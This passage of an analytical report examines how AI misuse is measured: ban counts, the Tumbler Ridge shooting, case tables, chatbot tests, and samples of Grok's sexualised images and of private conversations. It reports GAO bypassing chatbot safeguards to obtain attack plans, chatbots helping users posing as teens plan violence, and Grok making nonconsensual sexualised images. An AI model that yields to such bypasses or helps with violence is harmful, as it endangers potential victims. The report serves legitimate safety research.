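| Each network account has a 1% chance of a flag | 39% | 890 | 795 | −11% |
| Each network account has a 0.5% chance of a flag | 22% | 543 | 622 | +14% |

If one operator ran all 50 accounts from a single script, a filter would either recognise the script and flag every account or miss them all. The network would then be no easier to find than one person, and bans would rise in proportion to the number of harmful users. Small cells of the kind Beam recommended have a weaker effect. Bans still fall with cells of ten, but rise with cells of five. If organised users instead hide better, their accounts have to be about seven times as hard to flag as an isolated user's before bans stop falling. Even where bans rise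 by 13% or 14%, the rise is far smaller than the 125% increase in harmful users.

Flags on unconnected users can also be correlated. CIR found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the requests it collected, including dozens of near-identical prompts that users seemed to have copied and pasted. A new filter for one popular phrase could flag thousands of unconnected users in an afternoon. If half of the isolated users in year two had used that phrase, the filter would add 3,800 bans without any increase in misuse.

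Some detection methods can't find isolated users. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a calculation in which the authorities detect links between members, so they are very likely to find tightly connected groups above a certain size.

Studies of terrorist plots disagree about whether acting alone helps plotters succeed. In START's data on jihadist plots, the authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled 82%, yet 63% of definite or possible lone wolves had some success. Two-thirds of the plots involved only one person, but START classed just 14% as the work of true lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people they took to be fellow believers. Many of the other solo plotters had presumably confided in an informant or undercover officer.

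In other data, by contrast, lone actors succeeded less often than groups. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) covers US plots of all ideologies from 1980 to 2015. Among the 475 plots with a known number of participants, 50% of one-person plots succeeded at least partly, compared with 61% of those with two or three participants and 73% of those with four or more. Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (2024) describes 143 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales, of whom 30% of lone actors completed their plan, compared with 41% of those in groups. Lone actors were also more likely to signal their intentions online.

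These results count against Woo's figures, but they don't measure detection directly. A plot in the 2016 study could fail because a bomb didn't work or the plotter gave up, and groups may be more competent. The British sample also leaves out anyone the police never caught.

The 2016 study's most useful finding for AI is that plots with no more than two known preparatory acts succeeded 68% of the time, while those with more than ten succeeded only 23.5% of the time. The same formula works if requests to a chatbot take the place of network members. If each harmful request has a 2% chance of triggering a flag, someone acting alone who makes 50 requests has a 64% chance of being discovered. A company may therefore be most likely to miss people who misuse its model only once or twice, whether or not they belong to a group.

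### How to read a change in bans

To tell whether a fall in bans means less harm, a reader needs to know how the numbers of organised and isolated users have changed, how likely the company is to catch each type, and how much harm each does. Estimating the harm that remains also requires knowing when users are banned, how often they return, and how many bans are mistaken. Outsiders know almost none of this about a company like Anthropic, which publishes one total for all its bans.

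Published methods could supply parts of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how to estimate the prevalence of such content daily, with margins of error. To fill in *n*, a company would have to sample users as well as content and work out which users were acting together. Kaplan (2010), in *Terror Queues*, estimates the number of undetected plots from how busy undercover agents are, treating plots like customers waiting for service. His method might suit a team of investigators working through suspicious accounts, but a company would learn little from it about misuse that only an automatic filter could catch. Comparing overlapping lists of known cases is another way to estimate how many remain undetected.

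Meta's reporting shows what an independent estimate of fake accounts adds to a count of removals. Meta told the UK Parliament that its quarterly removals of fake Facebook accounts had ranged from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures alone don't show whether the problem had also halved. For two later quarters, Meta (2026) also estimates the fake accounts still active. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, removals rose by 59%, from 692 million to 1.1 billion, while fake accounts went from about 4% of daily active people to 5%. Because Meta rounds these percentages, the true share may hardly have changed.

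Even without such an estimate, splitting the ban total would help. In the two-year example, separate figures would show bans of network accounts falling from 1,846 to 923 and bans of isolated users rising from 100 to 400. If the company caught the same share of isolated users in both years, a reader could tell that isolated misuse had quadrupled without knowing that the share was 5%. If the share had instead doubled to 10% in the second year, the 400 bans would mean 4,000 isolated users, not 8,000.

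## What case reports of attackers who used chatbots show

The number of bans doesn't show whether banned users came back or what they did afterwards. Police investigations, lawsuits and company statements supply some of that history for a few people who went on to attack others. The fullest record is of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old who lived in the town. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time.

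Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured 27 other people and killed herself. Ten days later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned her without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster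 DW reported.

Neither side disputes these facts. Much of the rest of what the public has heard about the case comes from lawsuits, and by early December 2026 no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable.

### What the lawsuits allege

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. In September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints and the province also sued, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

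The most serious allegation concerns OpenAI's decision not to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's own investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says the complaint describes two such recommendations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of the public relations side had no part in the decision and that political considerations played no role. His denial does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

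The two sides also describe the conversations differently. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT went along with her violent plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that the chatbot turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help. Both accounts could be true, because the number of refusals doesn't show what share of her violent requests the chatbot refused. 1,800 refusals would be 90% of 2,000 violent requests but 9% of 20,000.

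It is also in doubt whether she acted alone. The day after the shooting, police said they believed she had. In October, a US grand jury indicted James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, for conspiracy to murder, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). Prosecutors say that the two communicated every day for the six months before the attack, and that Bryant knew about the plan and sent money, according to ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026). They have not yet proved this in court.

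If the charges are right, Van Rootselaar confided in both a chatbot and a friend, and neither the company nor the friend called the police. The case would fit the older finding that most lone attackers tell somebody, but it would complicate Varga's worry that future attackers will confide in chatbots instead of people.

### What the counts would record

In a full set of enforcement figures, this case would add one banned account to the total for June 2025. It would add nothing to the number of operations, threat actors or police referrals. OpenAI gave police the second account after the shooting, which would add one referral if OpenAI counted it as one. The figures would then include two actions against a dangerous user, but not the fact that she had killed eight people.

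In the numerical model's terms, the company caught her, but *r*, the share of the remaining harm that a banned user does anyway, was close to 1.

The number of referrals would also depend on when OpenAI reviewed the account. OpenAI did not refer it in June 2025. O’Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible in the months before the shooting, with advice from mental health and police experts, and that it would refer the same account under its February 2026 criteria.

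The Tumbler Ridge case gives mixed evidence for the strong claim that companies find organised misuse more easily than isolated misuse. An automated filter flagged a teenager whose account had no known link to any other, so acting alone did not hide her. OpenAI lost track of her when she returned, and it might have recognised a returning group more easily from shared equipment and habits. But the most criticised decision came after the filter had flagged her and before she returned. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user, so it may have detected and banned many other people for violent conversations without anyone else knowing.

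### Other documented cases

*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) lists attacks and plots in which people used chatbots, including 2025 cases in Singapore, Israel, Finland, California and Nevada. Kye Allen, who researches extremism, wrote it for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which publishes research on extremists' use of technology. The table adds several other cases, including the Brazilian farmer whose messages OpenAI passed to the FBI.

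| Case | Reported use of AI | Known ties to others | Provider's action beforehand | How the use came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2021: attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II | Companionship and talk about the plan | None known | None known | Criminal case |
| Las Vegas, Nevada, January 2025: vehicle explosion | Planning | None known | None known | Investigation after the explosion |
| Florida State University, April 2025: shooting, two dead | Planning (alleged) | None known | None known | State investigation and lawsuits |
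| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: school stabbing | Planning | Ideas shared with misogynist online communities | None known | Apparently a manifesto sent to a newspaper |
| Greenwich, Connecticut, 2025: man killed his mother and himself | Conversations that allegedly fed his delusions | None known | None known | Press reports and lawsuits |
| France, case open in 2025: foiled jihadist plot by a 17-year-old | Preparation and, he says, radicalisation | Shared jihadist cause | None known | Criminal case |
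| Singapore, Israel and Palm Springs, California, 2025: a foiled plot, an attempted stabbing and a clinic bombing | Planning | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026: shooting, eight victims dead | Planning (alleged) | One alleged accomplice | Ban in June 2025 | Press reports and company statements |
| Brazil, 2026: alleged plan to kill a child and attack police | Discussion of the plan (alleged) | None known | Referral, followed by arrest | The referral |

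"None known" is a weak finding. Tumbler Ridge would have had the same entry under ties until October 2026, eight months after the attack.

The evidence for the rows also varies in quality. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* says the Las Vegas bomber reportedly used ChatGPT. OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the Florida shooting suspect used ChatGPT, while Bond describes this as alleged. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a related suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

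Most people in the table allegedly used a chatbot to plan something, which is different from a chatbot making them want to do it. Allen distinguishes between the two, and considers the attempt on the Queen's life the only confirmed case in which a chatbot helped to radicalise somebody towards political violence. Jaswant Singh Chail, who made the attempt at 19, had talked for weeks with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend and an angel. The French teenager might become a second case, but a defendant has an obvious reason to blame the software.

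An attacker who takes orders from nobody can still be connected to others through shared ideas. GNET (2025) links the Finnish attacker's alleged manifesto to the ideology of misogynistic "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Another GNET (2025) article reports that he filmed the stabbing, as many extremists before him had done, and that the footage later spread online. Researchers found this pattern of imitation and audience in leaderless movements, but the Connecticut killing seems to lack it. The man believed his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him, a fear a chatbot allegedly encouraged, and no movement could have claimed the killing.

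The Brazilian case is the only one in the table in which a company's report is known to have led to an arrest. No attack took place, so nobody can be certain whether the farmer would have carried one out. If arrests are counted as successes, this case is included whether OpenAI's report saved a child's life or put a harmless man in custody.

### How such cases come to light

Most of these cases became public because police already investigating an attack or plot examined the suspect's devices or accounts, or because victims sued. The table might miss an attacker who used a model on his own computer and wiped the disk, or one who attacked somewhere that police had no reason to look for chatbot use.

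Someone who used a chatbot to prepare an attack and then changed his mind is even less likely to appear in the table. Suppose 100 people plan attacks with a chatbot. The company refers 80 of them to the police, who stop them all without publicity, and the other 20 carry out their attacks. A researcher who collects reports of attacks will find only the 20 people the company missed, although it caught 80%. If the company had caught nobody and 80 people had given up, the researcher would find the same 20. Researchers therefore can't use the table to estimate the probability of detection.

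Lawsuits add detail that the companies would not have published. OpenAI opposed unsealing the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, citing the police investigation, a US law on electronic communications and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge rejected those arguments and allowed only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). But the lawyers on each side choose which passages to quote. The complete logs would let an outsider weigh the 1,800 refusals against everything else, but Bot Mutiny reported that what to seal was still being negotiated.

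The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Bond writes that before September, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. The 30 new Tumbler Ridge complaints nearly doubled that total in a day, though they involved no new attack. The Connecticut killing led to two suits, one from the mother's estate and one from the son's, and OpenAI called them parallel (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*).

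Most of the lawsuits concern ChatGPT, but it has hundreds of millions of users and would probably appear in many cases even if every chatbot carried the same risk. Its share of the lawsuits therefore doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its competitors.

### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The legal and public arguments about the Tumbler Ridge case depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. The answer varies with which of OpenAI's actions one imagines changing.

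If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, the police would have had eight months to intervene. They already knew about Van Rootselaar. Officers had been to the home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report that she was discussing gun violence with a chatbot might have persuaded them to keep the guns or watch her more closely. It might also have been filed with earlier concerns that had not prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs have a good argument that OpenAI removed a chance to stop her, but nobody can calculate from this case alone how good that chance was.

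Even if OpenAI had caught the second account, closing it might not have been enough, because she could have moved to another service. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's claim that she complained about ChatGPT's newer versions, said she would use a different AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but she may have continued elsewhere.

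It is even harder to judge what would have happened without a chatbot. The prosecution describes Bryant as a person who was already angry, had access to guns, watched recordings of earlier massacres and discussed her plans with a human being. About five months before the shooting, she had also joined a gore forum that several other mass shooters had used. People with all of these influences carried out school shootings long before chatbots existed. But her other sources of ideas and help do not rule out a contribution from the chatbot, which could have encouraged her on a day when she might have given up, or made the attack deadlier.

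The other cases present the same difficulty, and less is known about them. Even if police recover every message and learn what the attacker asked and when, they cannot establish what he would have done without an answer.

### Do chatbots make people more violent?

Some researchers doubt that chatbots raise the level of violence in general. Allen (2025) notes in *You Talkin' to Me?* that thousands of people have chatted with bots imitating serial killers and school shooters on Character.ai, a platform for AI personas. He sees no reason to believe that these chats generally lead to violence. He compares them with violent video games, which research has found do not make the average player more violent. On this view, most people who talk to a simulated murderer are curious or find it funny.

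The opposing argument concerns a small number of vulnerable people. A film is the same for everyone who watches it, but a chatbot responds to each user and, if it remembers past conversations, may build on them for months. If it tends to agree with its users, someone with delusions or a grievance may take each reply as confirmation. Varga makes a similar argument about extremists' grievances. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, worries that extremists could also build chatbots to recruit people. He tried a Character.ai bot that posed as an Islamic State commander and attempted to recruit him, although Allen thinks its creator was probably joking.

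Allen accepts part of both arguments. He expects radicalisation by chatbot to be extremely rare but still much more likely than violence inspired by a film such as *Taxi Driver*, which helped to inspire the man who shot Ronald Reagan. The two arguments are compatible because chatbots could leave almost everyone unaffected, calm some angry people and push a handful towards violence. The average effect might then be zero or even beneficial, although chatbots would have caused a few deaths.

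The growing number of cases is weak evidence about whether chatbots increase violence, because it would grow with chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose a country has 100 serious attacks every year, and attackers are as likely to use chatbots as everybody else. If the share of people using chatbots rises from 10% to 60%, the number of attackers who used one rises from about 10 to about 60. Newspapers would report six times as many of these cases without any increase in violence.

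National crime figures are also a weak test because attacks of this kind are rare. Suppose chatbots cause two of a country's 20 attacks in an average year. Without chatbots the average would be 18, but chance alone typically moves an annual total of 20 up or down by four or five. Researchers comparing years with and without chatbots would need almost 40 years of each to detect the difference at the usual statistical threshold. A flat national total therefore doesn't rule out that chatbots caused several attacks.

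### The data that would help

Case reports would be much more informative with a comparison group, such as people who posted on the same forums or had similar police records but did not attack. If attackers had used chatbots no more than this group, the case for a large effect would be much weaker. Even if attackers had used them far more, the decision to attack might have caused the extra use, because someone who has already decided to attack has more reason to ask about attacks.

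The order of events in complete chat logs could help separate these explanations. A user who arrives with a target and a date did not get the intention from the chatbot, though he may have got help from it. A user who first mentions violence after the chatbot has agreed with him for months is more likely to have been influenced by it. But grievances can deepen without encouragement, so researchers would need to compare his logs with those of similar users whose chatbots disagreed with them. Researchers can randomly assign people to more or less agreeable models and measure their attitudes, but they could not ethically wait to see who becomes violent.

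Sudden changes in access allow a more realistic test. In late October 2025, Character.ai announced that it would ban users under 18. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban took effect. They would have to measure something more common than murder, such as threats reported to schools or police, and check how many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another app.

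OpenAI already has some of the most useful records, which cover the accounts it has banned for violent conversations. With privacy protections, an independent team could follow these users through court and police records. If one in 1,000 later attacked somebody, referring every banned user would have sent the police to 999 harmless people for every attacker. If the rate were one in 20, not referring banned users to the police would be very hard to defend. The rate would show how much danger a ban for violence usually signals, but it would not prove that a chatbot caused any of the attacks.

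## What tests and samples of AI output measure

Bans, referrals and case reports all begin with a user whom somebody noticed. Researchers can avoid depending on this by studying what AI systems produce. Some send a chatbot their own requests and grade its answers. Others sample what a system has produced for real users and estimate how much of it is harmful.

### Tests of chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four did. Two produced information for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was viable.

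GAO's prompts triggered each chatbot's safeguards, which included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. GAO then bypassed them with common techniques. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, the safeguards could detect a danger without linked accounts, but detection was not enough to prevent it.

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample. Even if such attempts worked only 47% of the time, all four would succeed about one time in 20. GAO also gave each chatbot only one of the two scenarios, chosen at random, so the results can't be used to rank the chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that the results also don't show how often ordinary users could get the same help. An impulsive teenager, for example, might give up at the first refusal.

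GAO adds that the information already existed, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, researchers could give a second team the same task with only a search engine. The chatbots would matter much less if the second team needed two days than if it needed two months.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for ISD by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), tested whether ten chatbots reinforce extremist beliefs. Six were mainstream general-purpose chatbots, three were companions designed to act like friends, and one was Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use. Two analysts held separate conversations with each chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, they played a curious user, a convinced extremist and an extremist who wanted to act.

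That made 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses. Each conversation began with two standard prompts, after which the analysts followed a loose script and improvised, without deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. Both analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and then discussed their disagreements. A score of 4 or more counted as high risk:

| Systems | Responses | High-risk responses | Share |
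|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose chatbots | 1,080 | 21 | 1.9% |
| Three companions | 540 | 33 | 6.1% |
| Arya | 180 | 162 | 90% |

The companion chatbot Nomi and Google's Gemini gave 36 of the 54 high-risk responses from mainstream chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude gave none. The most common fault in high-risk responses was endorsing or introducing a conspiracy theory. No system encouraged violence, and even Arya argued against violence.

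The average score, excluding Arya, rose from 1.6 for the first response to 2.1 for the tenth. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim at the start of a conversation but adopted it by the end. A test with only one question per conversation would have missed these changes.

The rate of high-risk responses depends on which systems the researchers chose. It was 3.3% for the mainstream systems but 12% with Arya included. Each system also has equal weight, although far more people use ChatGPT than Nomi. Neither percentage therefore estimates how often real conversations about extremism produce high-risk responses.

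A model can also score zero when its true rate is well above zero. ChatGPT scored zero across 180 responses, but these came from only 18 conversations, and responses within one conversation tend to resemble each other. If each conversation counts as one observation, zero in 18 is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

Another test produced results that seem to conflict with ISD's. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes work by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. In late 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys took ten chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten, including ChatGPT, were willing to help, and only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Both results could be right, because a chatbot may argue against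 an extremist's beliefs and still answer his practical questions.

### Availability is not use

These tests measure what a person can get from a chatbot by asking in a certain way. Shop inspectors do something similar when they send a 15-year-old to buy beer. If 12 of 20 shops sell it to him, the inspectors learn how readily those shops sell to minors, but little about how much teenagers drink.

The number of harmful answers a chatbot gives depends on how many harmful requests it receives and how often it fails to refuse them. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, while harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 20,000. The chatbot would then give 200 harmful answers instead of 100. A test would correctly show a tenfold improvement in the model, even though the number of harmful answers had doubled.

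Many people who get a harmful answer do nothing with it. Dukić and colleagues note that there is little data on how conversations about extremism relate to real-world action. The few known cases of actual attackers are better evidence of that relationship, despite their gaps.

Tests are still useful for studying diffuse harm, because nobody has to find the harmful users first. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to anyone who rewords the question twice will give it to a person acting alone as well as to a gang member. An outsider can run the test without the company's cooperation. The results go out of date when the company replaces the model, so tracking changes over time would require repeating the test on each new version.

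### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning

A company can estimate how common something is among its users by sampling their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that these rates represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

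OpenAI's estimate is a useful precedent for measuring misuse, although suicidal planning is not misuse and most of the people it counts were presumably a danger to nobody else. The estimate is a rate with a stated denominator, and it did not depend on whether OpenAI had banned or referred anybody. OpenAI could publish the share of weekly users who ask for help with violence in the same form.

The measured size of the problem depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the rate for users, even though the message figure included implicit signs. Someone who mentions suicide once in a week of otherwise unrelated messages counts fully in the user rate but adds only one message to the message rate.

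Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one also requires knowing how many of the same people are counted again each week. Over a year, 0.15% of users would be affected if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% if they were different people every week. The two cases would call for very different kinds of help.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. It expected to revise its definitions and said future figures might not be comparable. A fall in the rate could therefore come from a narrower definition. Labelling an old sample under the new definition would help to check whether it did.

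The same document includes results from controlled tests, which are easy to confuse with the sample. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million users therefore does not show that ChatGPT mishandled conversations with 108,000 people a week.

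### Millions of images from Grok

Grok posts many of its images publicly on X, so outsiders could take a sample without waiting for the company to publish one. At the end of December 2025, X made it easy to alter photographs of real people with Grok. Elon Musk, who owns X, then shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

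CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to the whole and estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scaled up to an estimated 23,338.

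Scaling up is sound if the sample is random, but it doesn't give exact figures, and the estimates are less precise for rarer things. With a sample of 20,000 images, chance would move the total by about 30,000 either way, which is only 1%. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" created far more uncertainty than chance did. CCDH included people in sexual positions, people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, and people covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A holiday photograph of someone in a swimsuit could qualify. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original pictures. It therefore could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, which had already been sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented, as The Independent explained in an article carried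 by Newswav.

Other estimates differed widely:

| Who made the estimate | What they looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone, 11 days | About 3 million, or 190 a minute |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women, nine days | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of images |
| Copyleaks, an AI detection company | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed, one day | About one a minute |

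Indicator reported the Copyleaks figure, which the company called conservative. TechSpot reported another researcher's calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

The first two estimates are closer than their totals suggest. The New York Times used AI models to look for sexualised women in 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand, while CCDH also counted men and children. For women alone, CCDH's estimate was almost two million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. The two teams used different samples and methods but got similar results when counting roughly the same thing, so it is hard to dismiss the scale as an artefact of one group's definition.

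Neither total is a count of victims. One woman might appear in 50 images, and an image of an invented woman in a bikini has no victim. A count of sexualised images also leaves out some abuse. CIR found that about a third of the abusive requests aimed at men were not explicitly sexual, though users meant them to humiliate. Some were for racial caricatures, such as a man dressed as a "terrorist".

Even the lower New York Times estimate represents a very large amount of harm. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. People who used Grok could see each other's requests and results on X and copy them without anyone organising them, so a count of disrupted operations might have included none of this harm.

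On 8 January X limited image generation through its Grok account to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell significantly. The next week X said it would stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Bans alone therefore don't explain the decline, and a count of banned users would not include either of these measures.

### What a later sample of Grok found

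The later study of Grok by Fontana and colleagues, which measured how concentrated the abuse was among users, also estimated how common it was. The researchers used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times over five weeks in February and March 2026, and collected about two million conversations. They analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% (2.94% without the 57 first-person requests). Daily rates were mostly in the low single digits, with one peak above 6%, and the abuse continued throughout the period.

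Comparing this figure with CCDH's 65% does not show that X had cut the abuse by 95%, because the two studies used different definitions. CCDH counted any image that looked sexualised, while the Delft researchers required an explicit request about a real person and an answer that complied. X had tightened its rules by then, and the abuse probably did fall, but measuring the fall would require applying one definition to both periods.

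The rate also depends on the denominator. The 1,526 cases were 3% of the conversations with images but about 0.07% of all the Grok conversations collected.

The study also shows how hard it is to know what a sample missed. The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or moderators had deleted them, and abusive images may be more likely to be missing. Even if all of these conversations were abusive, the rate would have been below 6%.

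Cases that the AI model failed to flag are a greater concern. Three researchers reviewed 100 conversations that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not. They found that it missed very few real cases and concluded that this error was probably limited. But the model had left 47,398 conversations unflagged, so a single miss among the 100 unflagged ones they checked would scale up to about 470 and raise the overall rate from 3% to 4%. Checking several thousand unflagged conversations would have given a firmer answer, but it would also have exposed more people to disturbing material.

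### Sampling private conversations

Grok was unusual because so much of its output was public. For most chatbots, only the company can sample the output. Grok's app and website also make images in private, which none of these samples could include. Even collecting public data depends on whether the platform tolerates it. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research on AI-generated sexual images by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group.

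Some social media companies already draw such samples. YouTube's "violative view rate", like Meta's prevalence figure, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Views are a poorer unit for a chatbot because usually only one person reads a private answer, so a bombing plan would count the same as a rude joke. The share of users or conversations makes more sense, ideally with a separate rate for each kind of harm.

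Privacy is a harder obstacle for AI companies because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Anthropic addresses this with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff can then see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations.

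Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations from the free and paid versions of Claude for individuals. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category. It costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network.

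Clio could help detect diffuse harm because it groups conversations by topic, whether or not the users are connected. If 5,000 strangers asked Claude to write threatening messages to former partners, their requests could form a group that staff would see.

Clio's privacy rules, however, discard small groups of conversations by design. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study that tries to extract private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of a million conversations, a use would then have to make up at least one in 20,000 to have its own group. A lone user planning an attack would disappear from the results, or the system would group him with people whose questions looked similar, such as chemistry students. Lowering the minimum would reveal more rare misuse but also make innocent people easier to identify.

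Any sample of AI output can also miss harm that isn't visible in the output itself. A reviewer can see that a sexualised picture of a named classmate is harmful, but a romance scammer's love letter looks like any other, so even a perfect random sample might put the rate of such scams near zero. Victims know what the letter was for, which is one reason to survey them. Surveys of people harmed by deepfakes do this for images.

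### When one user in ten million is dangerous

Sampling works well for harms that are fairly common. If 0.15% of users show a certain sign, a random sample of 100,000 users should contain about 150 of them. The estimate would usually fall between 0.13% and 0.17%, so a company would notice if the true rate doubled.

Suppose that 120 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users, or one in ten million, are planning a serious attack. A random sample of 100,000 users would almost certainly include none of them, and a sample of a million would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any. If their number doubled to 240, either sample would most likely still include none, and the company would report no change.

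The company could instead screen every user automatically. Suppose the screen catches 99% of dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, which would be very good for a task this hard. It would catch 119 of the 120 dangerous users, but it would also flag about 1.2 million of the 1.2 billion people who were planning nothing, so about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

The same screen does much better when the thing it looks for is more common:

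| True rate among 1.2 billion users | Harmful users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1.8 million | 1.78 million | 1.2 million | 60% |
| One in 10,000 | 120,000 | 118,800 | 1.2 million | 9% |
| One in ten million | 120 | 119 | 1.2 million | 0.01% |

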